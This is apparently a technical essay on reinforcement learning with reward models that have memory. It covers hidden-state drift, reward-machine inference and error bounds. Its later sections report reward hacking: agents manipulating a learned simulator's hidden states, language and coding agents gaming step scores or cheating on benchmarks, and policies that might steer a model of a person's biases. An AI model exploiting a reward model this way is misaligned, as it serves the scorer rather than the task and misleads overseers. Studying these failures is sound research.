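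A less drastic option is to freeze only the LSTM and retrain the part that turns its memory into a reward. New labels could then change the reward for the treasure without changing how the memory represents the key, but they could not make the LSTM store something it didn't already store, such as a battery's charge. To allow that, designers could add new LSTM units alongside the frozen ones. The policy's weights on the new inputs would start at zero, so its behaviour would not change until it learned to use them.

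**Updating the reward model from its old weights** usually keeps the hidden state's encoding similar, but the model can lose what it learned from earlier labels. *FLoRA* (2025) shows this catastrophic forgetting in a reward model for a drawer-closing robot, fine-tuned on new preferences. It reduces the forgetting with low-rank adaptation, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low-rank matrix with few adjustable numbers. Training on old labels alongside the new ones also helps. The encoding can still drift under low-rank updates, because reversing the sign of one LSTM unit changes each weight matrix by a matrix of rank two at most.

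**Using a slowly moving copy.** The wrapper can compute both $h$ and the reward from a copy whose weights $\bar\psi$ follow those of the latest model, $\psi$:

$$\bar\psi \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\psi + \tau\,\psi.$$

Early and colleagues updated the target copies of their value networks in this way, with $\tau = 0.005$. At that rate, a copy would move halfway to the latest model in 139 updates if the latest model stayed fixed. The policy would have more time to adapt, but it would also keep learning from a reward that people had already corrected.

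Averaging weights works only if the two models use similar encodings. If a unit is reversed in the latest model, the copy's corresponding weights pass through zero as they move from $w$ towards $-w$. At that point the unit outputs zero whatever the agent has done, so the copy no longer records the key. A slow copy therefore shouldn't follow a model that restarts from fresh weights.

Kim and colleagues retrained the reward model in rounds 10,000 steps apart when they taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to perform two backflips in one jump. The policy first explored for 10,000 steps with an intrinsic reward. In each round, the researchers asked for 100 human comparisons, trained the Preference Transformer for 100 epochs and relabelled the rewards in the replay buffer. Three rounds, with 300 comparisons in total, were enough for the policy to learn the double backflip. An agent with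 a memoryless reward model failed to learn it.

This is evidence that a policy can learn from a reward model with memory while that model is being retrained. It isn't evidence about hidden-state drift, because the published procedure doesn't mention giving the policy the model's memory. It also doesn't specify whether each round started from fresh weights.

Retraining the reward model less often gives the policy more time to recover from each change, but also more time to exploit the current model's errors. If retraining completely changes how the hidden state encodes information, the policy's performance may drop each time, even if retraining is rare.

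**Mapping the coordinates.** After retraining, both models can process the same stored episodes. This gives pairs of hidden states, $h_i$ from the old model and $\tilde h_i$ from the new one. A linear map $A$ from new coordinates to old ones can then be fitted by least squares:

$$\min_A \sum_i \lVert h_i - A \tilde h_i \rVert^2.$$

The policy receives $A\tilde h$ instead of $\tilde h$. For the reversed unit in the corridor, the solution is $A = -1$. The policy again receives 0.9 when it has the key, and its return rises from 0 back to 2 without further learning. A linear map can exactly undo any combination of sign reversals and swapped units.

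If the new memory records something the old one did not, no map to the old coordinates can express it, and the policy would need extra inputs. A more flexible map could also reproduce the old memory's mistakes, such as recording that the agent has a key after any first move. Errors may accumulate if each new model is mapped onto the previous one, so it would be safer to map every new model onto the first for as long as the first model's distinctions remain useful.

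A recurrent policy has its own memory, so drift in the reward model's hidden state doesn't affect its inputs. The policy still has to relearn its behaviour when the reward changes, and it may need to remember different things. Training it from a replay buffer also brings back the problem of outdated memory values, in the milder form seen in R2D2.

According to *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025), most researchers avoid recurrent off-policy methods because of the computation and time they require. The paper reduces both by combining trainable and fixed layers, and reports a 35.6% improvement in a standard average of Atari scores from adding recurrent memory to leading agents that lack it.

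If only the critic reads $h$, drift doesn't immediately change the policy's actions, but it distorts the critic's estimates, so the policy may learn the wrong things until the critic adapts.

### Letting the policy learn faster than the reward model

Several of these remedies rely on the policy adapting faster than the reward model changes. The theory of two-timescale stochastic approximation makes this precise. Let the reward model's parameters $\psi$ change with step size $\alpha_k$ at update $k$, and the policy's parameters $\theta$ with step size $\beta_k$. If $\alpha_k/\beta_k$ tends to zero, the reward model eventually stays almost constant while the policy adapts, so the policy remains close to $\theta^*(\psi)$, its solution for the current reward model. The reward model then learns as if the policy had fully adapted to it before each update.

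For example, $\alpha_k = 1/k$ and $\beta_k = 1/k^{0.6}$ give a ratio of $k^{-0.4}$, which is 0.004 after a million updates. Convergence proofs typically require the following:

- Both series of step sizes have infinite sums, so learning never stalls, while the sums of their squares are finite, so random noise dies out.
- For every fixed reward model, the policy's updates converge to a single solution $\theta^*(\psi)$, which changes smoothly with $\psi$.
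- The reward model's updates converge if the policy is always at $\theta^*(\psi)$.
- The parameters stay within bounds, and the noise in the updates averages to zero.

A policy that always takes the best action violates the smoothness condition. If two routes have learned returns of 2.00 and 1.99, a tiny change in the reward model can reverse their order and switch the policy from one route to the other. A randomness bonus, as in Soft Actor-Critic, makes the policy change more gradually. With a bonus of size 0.1, the policy takes the better route 52.5% of the time, so swapping the two returns changes each route's probability by only 5 percentage points.

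The argument fails if the reward model is retrained from fresh weights, because $\psi$ jumps however small the later steps are. Deep reinforcement learning also tends to use constant step sizes and networks with many equally good solutions, so the theorem is at best a guide.

*Scrutinize What We Ignore* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studies the closest practical analogue, a policy that reads the output of another network while that network is still learning. The agent must handle many related tasks, such as running in different directions. An encoder summarises recorded experience from a task as a representation $Z$, which the policy uses to identify the task. Training alternates between the encoder and the policy.

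Their main theorem limits how much performance can fall in one round. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the representations before and after the encoder's update, $Z^*$ the ideal one, and $\epsilon^*$ the improvement that the policy update would bring with the ideal representation. Then

$$J_{\text{after}} - J_{\text{before}} \;\ge\; \epsilon^* - \frac{2 R_{\max} L_z}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, 2\,|Z_2 - Z^*| + |Z_2 - Z_1| \,\big],$$

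where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $L_z$ limits how strongly the policy reacts to changes in $Z$. The term $|Z_2 - Z_1|$ is the drift. Even an update that brings the encoder closer to the ideal can remove the guarantee of improvement if it moves the representation too far at once.

The bound is very conservative. With $R_{\max} = L_z = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the leading factor is 200, so the bound allows an average drift of 0.05 to reduce the return by 10, the highest return possible. The theorem also assumes a fixed true reward, but retraining a reward model changes the reward too. It doesn't cover the corridor policy, which has no finite $L_z$ because of its sharp threshold at $h = 0$.

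Zhang and colleagues then tested five training schedules with three types of encoder on simulated robots, with eight runs each. The standard schedule updates the encoder once per policy update. The other four update it once every two or three policy updates, or two or three times per policy update. The standard schedule did not give the best final performance on any benchmark. Less frequent encoder updates beat it more often than extra updates did, and they also saved training time.

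Extra encoder updates helped in some cases, so updating the encoder more slowly isn't always better. It is also not very surprising that one of the four alternatives beat the single standard schedule each time. The safest conclusion is that the relative speed of the two networks affects performance and is worth tuning.

Their algorithm also controls drift directly, by delaying the encoder's update until the policy has improved enough and then stopping it once the representation has moved by a set amount. A reward model's updates could follow the same rule, with drift measured on a fixed set of stored episodes. This would limit how quickly new labels take effect.

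Training the encoder first and then freezing it produced significantly different performance from joint training. The paper attributes this to the frozen encoder keeping whatever errors it has when policy training begins. Freezing a reward model involves the same trade-off.

Training the memory slowly can also help when the memory belongs to the policy. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) found that a low learning rate for the recurrent part of its agent was crucial for stable training. In one set of experiments, that rate was 0.000003, compared with 0.0001 for the layers that read the memory.

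### How policies cope with a changing world model

The Dreamer agents show that a policy can learn from a changing internal representation. They train a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions and what reward will follow. The policy takes the world model's internal state as input and trains on sequences the model generates. In Dreamer 3, the world model keeps learning while the policy trains. Timor and colleagues note that this agent trained successfully on a diverse range of control tasks with a single configuration. Dreamer 4 extends the approach to long tasks learned from recorded data.

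Dreamer 3's success doesn't automatically carry over to a retrained reward model. Its world model changes through small, frequent updates to its existing weights, and its policy trains on newly generated sequences, which always use the current encoding. A reward model retrained from scratch every few thousand steps, with old hidden states left in the buffer, has neither advantage.

Timor and colleagues also derive a bound on how far errors in a learned model can change a policy's return. In principle, it could limit the effect of replacing one reward model with another, with the memory counted as part of the state. The bound requires

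$$\gamma L_f (1 + L_\pi) < 1,$$

where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ measure how strongly the next state and the policy's action respond to small differences in the current state. If the memory keeps the key for good, a difference in $h$ persists from step to step, so $L_f$ is at least 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_\pi$ then has to be below about 0.01. The bound therefore applies only to policies that hardly react to the memory.

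### The missing experiment

An arXiv search covering 2025 and 2026 found no study measuring hidden-state drift in a policy that reads a learned reward model's memory. Early and colleagues left repeated rounds of reward and policy learning to future work.

Their published material includes the trained reward models, so a first test would need no new labels. For each task, they trained ten models of each design from separate random initialisations. One could take an agent trained with one model's memory, switch the wrapper to another model, and measure how far the true return falls and how long the agent takes to recover. Repeating the test with mapped coordinates would show how much of the fall comes from the encoding alone. Switching instead to a copy of the original model fine-tuned on additional trajectories would give the same measurements for small updates.

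A simpler measurement would use stored episodes instead of running the agent. Both reward models can process the same episodes, and the policy can choose an action at each step from the old hidden state and again from the new one. The share of steps on which the two actions differ shows how much the drift matters to that policy. Even a large shift would not raise this share if it were confined to coordinates the policy ignores, but a small shift across a decision threshold would.

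## When the memory is a finite machine that is still being learned

If the reward's memory is a finite-state machine instead of an LSTM, a learner can compare an old memory with a new one exactly. Several methods that learn the machine and the policy together have convergence proofs. Most of them assume that the environment gives the agent the true reward as it acts, but a project that trains a reward model on human labels doesn't have that reward to check against.

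### Q-learning on pairs of state and node

A reward machine has a finite set of nodes $u$, a starting node $u_0$ and two rules. After each move, a labelling function turns the transition into an event $\ell = L(s, a, s')$, such as "reached the key". The rule $\delta_u(u, \ell)$ then gives the next node, and $\delta_r(u, \ell)$ gives the reward. In the three-cell corridor, the event is the cell where the move ends, and two nodes are enough:

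| Node before the move | Move ends in L | Move ends in M | Move ends in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no key) | go to $u_1$, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| $u_1$ (has the key) | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 1 |

The node changes when the agent arrives at L, one step earlier than $h$ changed in the original version, but every sequence of moves earns the same rewards.

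The product of the environment and the machine is the augmented MDP with $u$ in place of $h$, so the equivalence theorem applies. Its states are pairs $(s, u)$. The environment moves to $s'$ with its usual probabilities, and the node changes to $\delta_u(u, L(s, a, s'))$. With learning rate $\alpha$, Q-learning on the product makes this update after each move:

$$Q(s, u, a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(s, u, a) + \alpha \Big[ \delta_r(u, \ell) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q\big(s', \delta_u(u, \ell), a'\big) \Big].$$

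After each move, the learner can make this update for every node, not just the one the machine is in. Under the spectator condition, the move from $s$ to $s'$ would have had the same probability at any node, and the machine's two rules give the reward and next node that would have followed. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 under the name QRM, and Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*.

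Suppose an agent without the key moves from M to R and receives a reward of 0. The learner updates $Q(M, u_0, \text{right})$ with that reward. It also updates $Q(M, u_1, \text{right})$ with a reward of 1, so it learns the value of having the key at M before the agent has ever picked it up.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* uses the same fact to learn a model of the environment. Its algorithm, QR-Max, extends R-max, which assumes the highest possible reward for anything it has tried too few times and therefore explores it. R-max on the product has to try each action enough times at every pair $(s, u)$. QR-Max estimates the environment's response once for each state and action, and the machine's response once for each node and next state. The main quantity in its bound on the number of suboptimal steps is

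$$|S||A|\,m_E + |S||U|\,m_U \quad \text{instead of} \quad |S||U||A|\,m,$$

where $m_E$, $m_U$ and $m$ are the numbers of samples required. The experiments used $m_E = 39$ and $m_U = 1$. For a grid of 225 cells with four actions and ten nodes, the formulas give 37,350 for QR-Max and, with $m = 39$, 351,000 for R-max.

The table shows the average number of steps before the learned policy was statistically indistinguishable from the optimal one. QR-Max is given the current node but has to learn the machine's rules, while QR-MaxRM is given the rules and also uses each step to update every node.

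| Environment | QR-MaxRM | QR-Max | R-max on the product | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 4,150 | 14,483 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| 12 × 9 office | 3,125 | 24,222 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| 15 × 15 maze | 5,630 | 20,150 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

The maze has a nearby coffee machine worth 1 point and a more distant one worth 1,000. QRM spent most of its training exploiting the nearer one, although it had access to the reward machine. Updating every node helps the agent learn more from the moves it has made, but doesn't lead it to explore new parts of the maze.

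### A new machine after every wrong prediction

Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the learner knows the machine. Their algorithm, JIRP, starts with a guess and repeats four steps:

1. Run an episode of QRM with the current machine, recording the events and the rewards.
2. Compare the recorded rewards with the ones the machine predicts for the same events.
3. If they differ, add the episode to a list of counterexamples.
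4. Find the machine with the fewest nodes that reproduces every counterexample on the list, and continue with that machine.

In the corridor, suppose JIRP starts with a one-node machine that never gives a reward. By chance, the agent goes left once and then right three times, and earns 0, 0, 1, 1. The smallest machine that fits still has one node and rewards every arrival at R. The agent now goes straight to R and earns nothing, so this machine is wrong too. Fitting both episodes takes two nodes, but the switch between them could happen on reaching L or on returning to M. If JIRP picks M, an episode of right, left, right, right refutes that choice. The three counterexamples determine the machine except for what happens when an agent with the key returns to L.

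The convergence proof relies on JIRP having only finitely many machines to guess. JIRP picks the smallest machine that fits every counterexample, and the true machine always fits, so no guess has more nodes than the true one. With three events and rewards of 0 or 1, for example, there are only 8 one-node machines and 4,096 two-node machines. JIRP also never returns to a machine it has rejected, because the episode that refuted it stays on the list of counterexamples, so the guesses must eventually stop changing. If the final guess were still wrong about some possible episode, a fairly short episode would contradict it, and random exploration would find that episode with probability 1. After the last change, JIRP is ordinary Q-learning on a correct product MDP, so it converges to an optimal policy.

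The theorem requires episodes of at least $2^{|S|+1}(|U|+1) - 1$ steps, where $|U|$ is the number of nodes in the true machine. This is 47 steps for the corridor, but more than $10^{33}$ for a grid of 108 cells, where Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps. This length is sufficient but not necessary, so shorter episodes may work. The theorem also requires JIRP to find the smallest machine that fits the counterexamples each time, and deciding whether any machine of a given size fits them is NP-complete. Xu and colleagues used a fast heuristic that doesn't always find the smallest machine, so the guarantee doesn't cover their experiments.

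JIRP still learned quickly. In one task, a car had to obey right-of-way rules, which included stopping for exactly one time unit at each intersection on ordinary roads. JIRP found an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two baselines earned almost no reward in up to two million. One baseline was Q-learning with an added list of the events so far. The list didn't record their order or how often they occurred, so it could not represent the rule.

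### Passing values from one machine to the next

The basic version of JIRP discards all its learned values whenever the machine changes. An improved version keeps some of them by matching nodes between the old and new machines. Xu and colleagues call an old node and a new node equivalent if the two machines, started from those nodes, give the same rewards for every sequence of events. They prove that equivalent nodes have the same optimal action values in every state, so the learner can copy the values from the old node to the new one. The convergence theorem still holds with this transfer.

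Values learned with a wrong machine can still be useful. The one-node machine that rewards every arrival at R is equivalent to the node $u_1$ in the correct machine, because an agent with the key earns 1 for every arrival at R. The agent can therefore reuse the one-node machine's values for "has the key" and only has to learn the values for "no key" from scratch.

How much the learner can keep depends on where in the task the correction falls. If a counterexample reveals an extra requirement at the start, the nodes for later stages keep their values because their futures are unchanged. If it reveals a different reward at the end, the future changes for every node that can lead there, and none of their values transfer.

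*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) handles a change of automaton without matching nodes. Its Q-learning agents set nearly all values to zero, then replay the stored episodes, using the new automaton to recompute the node at each step. This is the finite version of recomputing $h$ in a replay buffer. Its R-max agents keep more of what they learned, because the estimated probabilities of moving between environment states don't depend on the automaton. They combine these estimates with the new automaton and need new data only for situations they have rarely tried.

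### Experiments that ask about the reward

With JIRP, the agent waits for counterexamples to turn up. An agent can also look for them, using Angluin's L\* algorithm. L\* builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a particular sequence earns the reward, and whether the current automaton is correct. The agent answers the first kind by trying to carry out the sequence, and the second by treating the current automaton as correct until an episode contradicts it.

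Gaon and Brafman combined both Q-learning and R-max with L\* and with EDSM, which works from recorded episodes. EDSM first builds a tree with a separate node for every sequence in the data, then merges nodes that the data doesn't distinguish. They prove that the two combinations with L\* converge to an optimal policy if a finite automaton can describe the reward and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They have no such proof for the combinations with EDSM.

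The proof also assumes that the agent eventually completes every sequence L\* queries. In a noisy environment this can take very many attempts, so their program stops after a set number and records the sequence as unrewarded, which may be wrong.

The experiments reflect this difference. In a bandit problem, the agent only chooses which arm to pull, so it can carry out any sequence. L\* did much better than EDSM on a reward that required pulling arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. In a 5 × 5 grid, a robot moved in the intended direction only 60% of the time and earned a reward for picking up fruit after cleaning every stain. R-max with EDSM learned a good policy in about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million when R-max had the correct automaton from the start. R-max with L\* made no significant progress and learned a large automaton that overfitted the map. For a simpler reward, picking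 up fruit after two moves to the right, L\* found the best policy while EDSM got stuck. When both rewards were available, none of the four combinations found the best policy.

*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of failed attempts by assuming that the agent already knows how the environment responds to its actions. The agent can then plan the quickest way to produce each sequence that L\* queries, including when to give up and reset. If each attempt succeeds with probability $\alpha$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-\alpha)^n$.

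They use Mealy machines, which attach rewards to transitions as in the corridor table, and alternate between learning the machine and exploiting it. While the agent follows the best policy for its current machine, it either earns the average reward the machine predicts or, with probability 1, eventually finds a counterexample. Acting on an overoptimistic machine therefore reveals its errors. For example, if the machine wrongly rewards going straight to R, the agent goes there and doesn't receive the reward.

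A pessimistic machine isn't corrected in this way. If it predicts that nothing in the corridor earns a reward, the agent has no reason to fetch the key and may never discover the mistake. Rens and colleagues therefore ask a human expert for an average reward that the agent should be able to earn. If the machine's best policy falls short of this figure, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample.

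They prove that the agent eventually earns at least the expert's figure if that figure is achievable. The figure may be below the optimum. In their office task it was 0.3 and the optimum was 0.383, so an agent could meet this guarantee and still miss more than a fifth of the available reward. If the figure is unachievable, the agent never stops looking for counterexamples.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay recover a machine without observing rewards or events. They assume access to an expert's action probabilities after any history. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. A logic solver then finds all the machines and event labels that satisfy these constraints. With $|S|$ states and at most $u_{\max}$ nodes, histories of length $|S|u_{\max}^2$ contain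 all the available information. This length is 256 steps for a 16-cell grid and four nodes, although nine steps were enough in a patrol task of this size.

Storing every constraint for nine-step histories took about 25 gigabytes. An active version looks for pairs of histories that half of the remaining machines send to the same node and half to different nodes. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, that rules out the machines that send both to the same node. If the expert acts the same way, that rules out none, because different nodes can lead to the same action. This version needed 0.15 gigabytes and reached the correct set of 36 solutions in 96.6% of trials by a length of 13. These solutions differed only in the names of the nodes and events. An LSTM's hidden state has the same ambiguity, but a finite machine has only finitely many ways to rename its nodes.

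### Acting on a belief about the node

So far, the agent has always known which events occurred. A robot with a camera may be unsure whether it has picked up the right object, and then it can't be sure of the current node either. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a partially observable problem over pairs $(s, u)$. The policy receives a belief $b_t(u)$, which assigns a probability to each node. Training requires the true rewards, but the finished policy can run without them.

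A simple way to update the belief uses the detector's probability $p_t(\ell)$ for each event:

$$b_t(u) = \sum_{u',\, \ell\,:\; \delta_u(u', \ell) = u} b_{t-1}(u')\, p_t(\ell).$$

This adds up the probabilities of all the ways to arrive at node $u$. It treats the detector's errors at different steps as independent, which they often aren't. In one of their examples, a mining robot has to bring gold to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. It assigns a 60% chance of gold to a certain cell. If it digs there five times, the formula raises its belief that it has gold to $1 - 0.4^5$, or 99%. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so digging again provides no new evidence and the belief should stay at 60%. The cell actually contains pyrite, so a robot using the formula would head for the depot without any gold.

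As an alternative, Li and colleagues predict the node directly from the whole history, so that the predictor can account for such connections. Of the three methods they analyse, only this one can give correct beliefs in general when part of the environment is hidden. If the environment's state is fully visible, not seeing the events doesn't lower the best achievable return, because the history still determines the node. The agent may have trouble learning which events its observations correspond to, though.

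Noise also undermines learning by counterexample. If the detector misses the key once, the recorded episode contradicts the true machine, and a method that must fit every episode will reject the true machine. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) extends JIRP to uncertain events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, which allows the machine to leave some episodes unexplained. Prob-IRM minimises the length of the machine's description plus a penalty for each unexplained episode, with a smaller penalty for episodes whose events are more doubtful. It learns a new machine when the agent produces an episode that the current one probably doesn't fit. Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than a recurrent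 policy.

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* replaces the machine's fixed rules with adjustable probabilities, so the whole model can train by gradient descent. A network estimates which event has occurred, and a table of learned probabilities updates the belief about the current node. In navigation tasks with five runs each, this generally beat recurrent policies, and allowing 30 nodes instead of 5 made little difference, though the model started with the correct number of event types. The model retrains at regular intervals and has no convergence proof. Its belief vector can drift like an LSTM's hidden state, since training doesn't require a node to keep its meaning.

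### Which guarantees survive with an LSTM

JIRP's proof relies on a finite list of candidates. An LSTM's weights are real numbers, so rejecting one setting leaves infinitely many others, including some that behave almost identically. Limited precision makes the number of settings finite on a computer, but even 100 weights of 32 bits each have $2^{3200}$ possible settings. JIRP's machines also can't grow beyond the true one because JIRP looks for the smallest machine that fits the data, whereas LSTM training doesn't look for the smallest network that fits.

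Value transfer needs an exact test of whether two memories will give the same rewards for every future sequence of events. A program can do this for two finite machines by running both on the same events and checking every pair of nodes they reach together, but for two LSTMs it can only compare rewards on a sample of sequences. An approximate match would still be useful. If two hidden states lead to rewards that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step of every sequence, their optimal values differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is at most 1. We can estimate $\varepsilon$ from stored episodes, but we can't be sure the estimate holds for behaviour the new policy hasn't tried yet.

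An LSTM reward model is also harder to refute. Its predictions are almost always slightly off, so an exact comparison would count nearly every episode as a counterexample. Human labels add noise and usually cover a whole clip. Even if the reward model is correct, people will sometimes prefer the lower-scoring clip, so one such answer doesn't refute the model. Each check also takes a person's time, whereas JIRP gets its checks automatically from the environment.

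Updating many memories from one step doesn't depend on any of these guarantees. While an LSTM reward model is frozen, a learner can take a real move from $s$ to $s'$, choose another hidden state $h$, and compute the reward and the next hidden state that would have followed. The spectator condition makes this as valid as it is for a finite machine. It would be sensible to choose hidden states from stored episodes that passed through similar environment states, because an arbitrary $h$ could be one that no history produces, where the reward model's output means little.

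A frozen reward model could also make L\* easier to use, because it can score any sequence of states and actions without the agent having to carry it out. If the rewards fall into a few clear levels, as in the Key task, L\* might extract a small machine whose nodes a person could inspect. That machine would reproduce any mistakes in the reward model's rule.

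## Errors in the learned memory, and policies that steer it

Freezing the reward model fixes what its hidden state means, but the state can still be wrong. Each hidden state is computed from the previous one, so an early mistake can affect every later reward. A policy that reads the memory can also learn to change it. Designers want this when the memory records whether the agent has a key, but it may be a problem when the memory records a person's mood.

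### How small errors add up

Let $h_t$ be the correct memory and $h'_t$ the learned one, written in the same encoding and equal at the start. Suppose each update adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. The gap $e_t$ between the two memories then satisfies $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \varepsilon$, which gives

$$e_T \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{1-L^T}{1-L}, \qquad \text{or } \varepsilon T \text{ if } L = 1.$$

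For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound has these values:

| $L$ | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1.02 | 3.1 | about 10,000 |

With $L = 0.9$, errors in the memory fade along with everything else it stores. A memory that keeps the key permanently can't lose its errors this way, because its $L$ is at least 1. An LSTM's output is bounded, so the error in each entry is at most 2, but its cell vector has no such bound.

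A network can also do better than the bound by using a unit with two stable values. Suppose that, with no new input, the unit replaces its value $x$ with $\tanh(2x)$ at each step. Values near 0.96 or −0.96 barely move, and a small error there shrinks to about 17% of its size at each step, while a small error near 0 doubles. Small errors around the stable values therefore disappear, but an error that carries the value across 0 becomes permanent, just as a reward machine that misses an event stays at the wrong node.

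To carry the memory error through to the return, suppose that the learned reward function is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$ when it has the correct memory, and that a memory error of size $e$ changes its output by at most $L_R e$. Adding up the discounted errors gives

$$|\text{error in return}| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{L_R\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}, \qquad \text{provided } \gamma L < 1.$$

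With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $L_R = 1$ and $\varepsilon_R = 0$, the bound is 9.2 for $L = 0.9$ and 100 for $L = 1$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so a bound of 100 is no guarantee. The policy that is best for the learned reward can fall short of the best true return by up to twice the bound, because the reward model may overestimate that policy's return and underestimate the truly best policy's return, each by the full bound.

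The more general bound of Timor and colleagues also has a term that grows with how strongly the policy reacts to its input. That term drops out here because the policy reads the same learned memory whichever reward scores it, and the memory doesn't affect the environment, so the states and actions are the same under either reward.

The bound held in all 525 combinations of environment, policy and model error tested. The median bound was about 65 times the actual error, but in the worst cases the two were almost equal. The error for a typical policy may therefore be much smaller than the bound, but an optimised policy isn't typical, because training selects it for its high predicted return.

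### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose 1,000 histories all have a true return of 0, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about 0, but the history with the highest predicted return scores 3.2 on average, and all of that is error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same effect in language models, where a reward model can be accurate on average over the labelled comparisons while optimisation concentrates on outputs where its error is large and positive.

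*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition for errors in transition models, the part of an MDP that determines the next state. Two transition models are exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. On the augmented state, $\delta$ is part of the transition model, so the definition covers errors in the memory. The corridor reward model that treats any first move as picking up the key is an example:

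| Policy | Return with the correct memory | Return with the learned memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key, then go to R | 2 | 2 |
| Go straight to R | 0 | 3 |

The paper proves that any two transition models produce some reversal of this kind over the set of all policies, including those that change over time, unless the models rank every policy identically or one of them rates all policies equally. The proof assumes finitely many states and discounted rewards. It does not show that the reversal affects the best policies, and a reversal between two poor policies may do no harm. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the reversals stay below a chosen size.

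Seeing $h$ can make an error easier to exploit. Suppose the corridor's key isn't in L, but the reward model wrongly records every visit to L as picking it up. The learner faces the same problem with this false key as it did with the real one. A policy that sees $h$ can collect 2 from the reward model, while a memoryless policy averages at most 0.5. Both earn nothing under the true rule. Hiding $h$ therefore reduces exploitation of the false key by the same factor as it reduces performance with a real one.

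Reading $h$ also helps a policy keep a false credit. If the credit fades over time, a policy that reads $h$ can return to L just before the reward stops, while a policy without $h$ has to guess when to return. But a policy can exploit some errors without memory. For example, when the reward model credits any first move, a memoryless policy that always goes right collects the full 3.

### Exploitation in practice

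*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes the benefit and the risk of giving a policy a learned hidden state. In a car-racing game, a controller given only an encoding of the current image scored 632. Adding the hidden state of a recurrent network that predicted the next image raised the score to 906 and made the car steadier in sharp corners.

In a second game, where the agent had to dodge fireballs, it trained entirely inside an environment generated by such a network. In early experiments, it learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and made fireballs disappear as they formed. According to the paper, access to the network's hidden states let the agent look for ways to manipulate them directly.

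The amount of randomness in the simulation made a large difference:

| Randomness setting | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game. In the first row, the monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so that row isn't evidence of manipulation. The paper also doesn't report a fireball agent trained without the hidden states, so it doesn't show how much access to them contributed. A reward model's memory is harder to manipulate in one respect, because real states and actions drive it and the agent can reach only hidden states that some possible history produces.

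Language models can over-optimise rewards that depend on a sequence of steps. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually taking the earlier steps into account. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that models trained on the sum of these scores learned to produce highly rated "thinking" steps without solving the problem. In another failure, a model put its whole answer into one step, which defeated the purpose of step-by-step scoring. The paper's remedy bases credit on the lowest step score, so extra high-scoring steps can't make up for a low-scoring one.

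*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that edit video. After the 30th training update, the reward for good intermediate steps kept rising while the reward for the finished result fell. The agents went on gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Lowering the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The average score on the first three types of task was then 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from rewarding only the result.

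More steps can make over-optimisation worse. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the gap between the score the agents optimised and their real performance widened as they were allowed more steps. Prompting the agents to criticise their own work reduced the cheating rate on one set of tasks from 78.5% to about 60% at some settings, but did not help at others.

These policies received scores but not the scorer's hidden state, so the studies don't measure what seeing $h$ adds. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) passes information in the opposite direction, giving the reward model information about the policy's changing internal state so that the policy no longer faces a fixed target. Its motivating example is a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, and the policy kept producing them until training collapsed.

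### When the memory stands for a person

The problems so far come from errors in the learned memory. A memory that describes the evaluator correctly raises a different problem, because the policy with the highest return may change the evaluator.

Early and colleagues raise a version of this in a footnote about cognitive biases. If a reward model has learned the peak-end rule from holiday ratings, should the agent plan for that bias or correct for it? A small example shows how much depends on the answer. Let $x_t$ be the traveller's enjoyment of day $t$, and suppose the final rating is the average of the best day and the last day:

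| Holiday | Enjoyment of each day | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 35 | 7 |
| Uneven | 4, 4, 10, 4, 9 | 31 | 9.5 |

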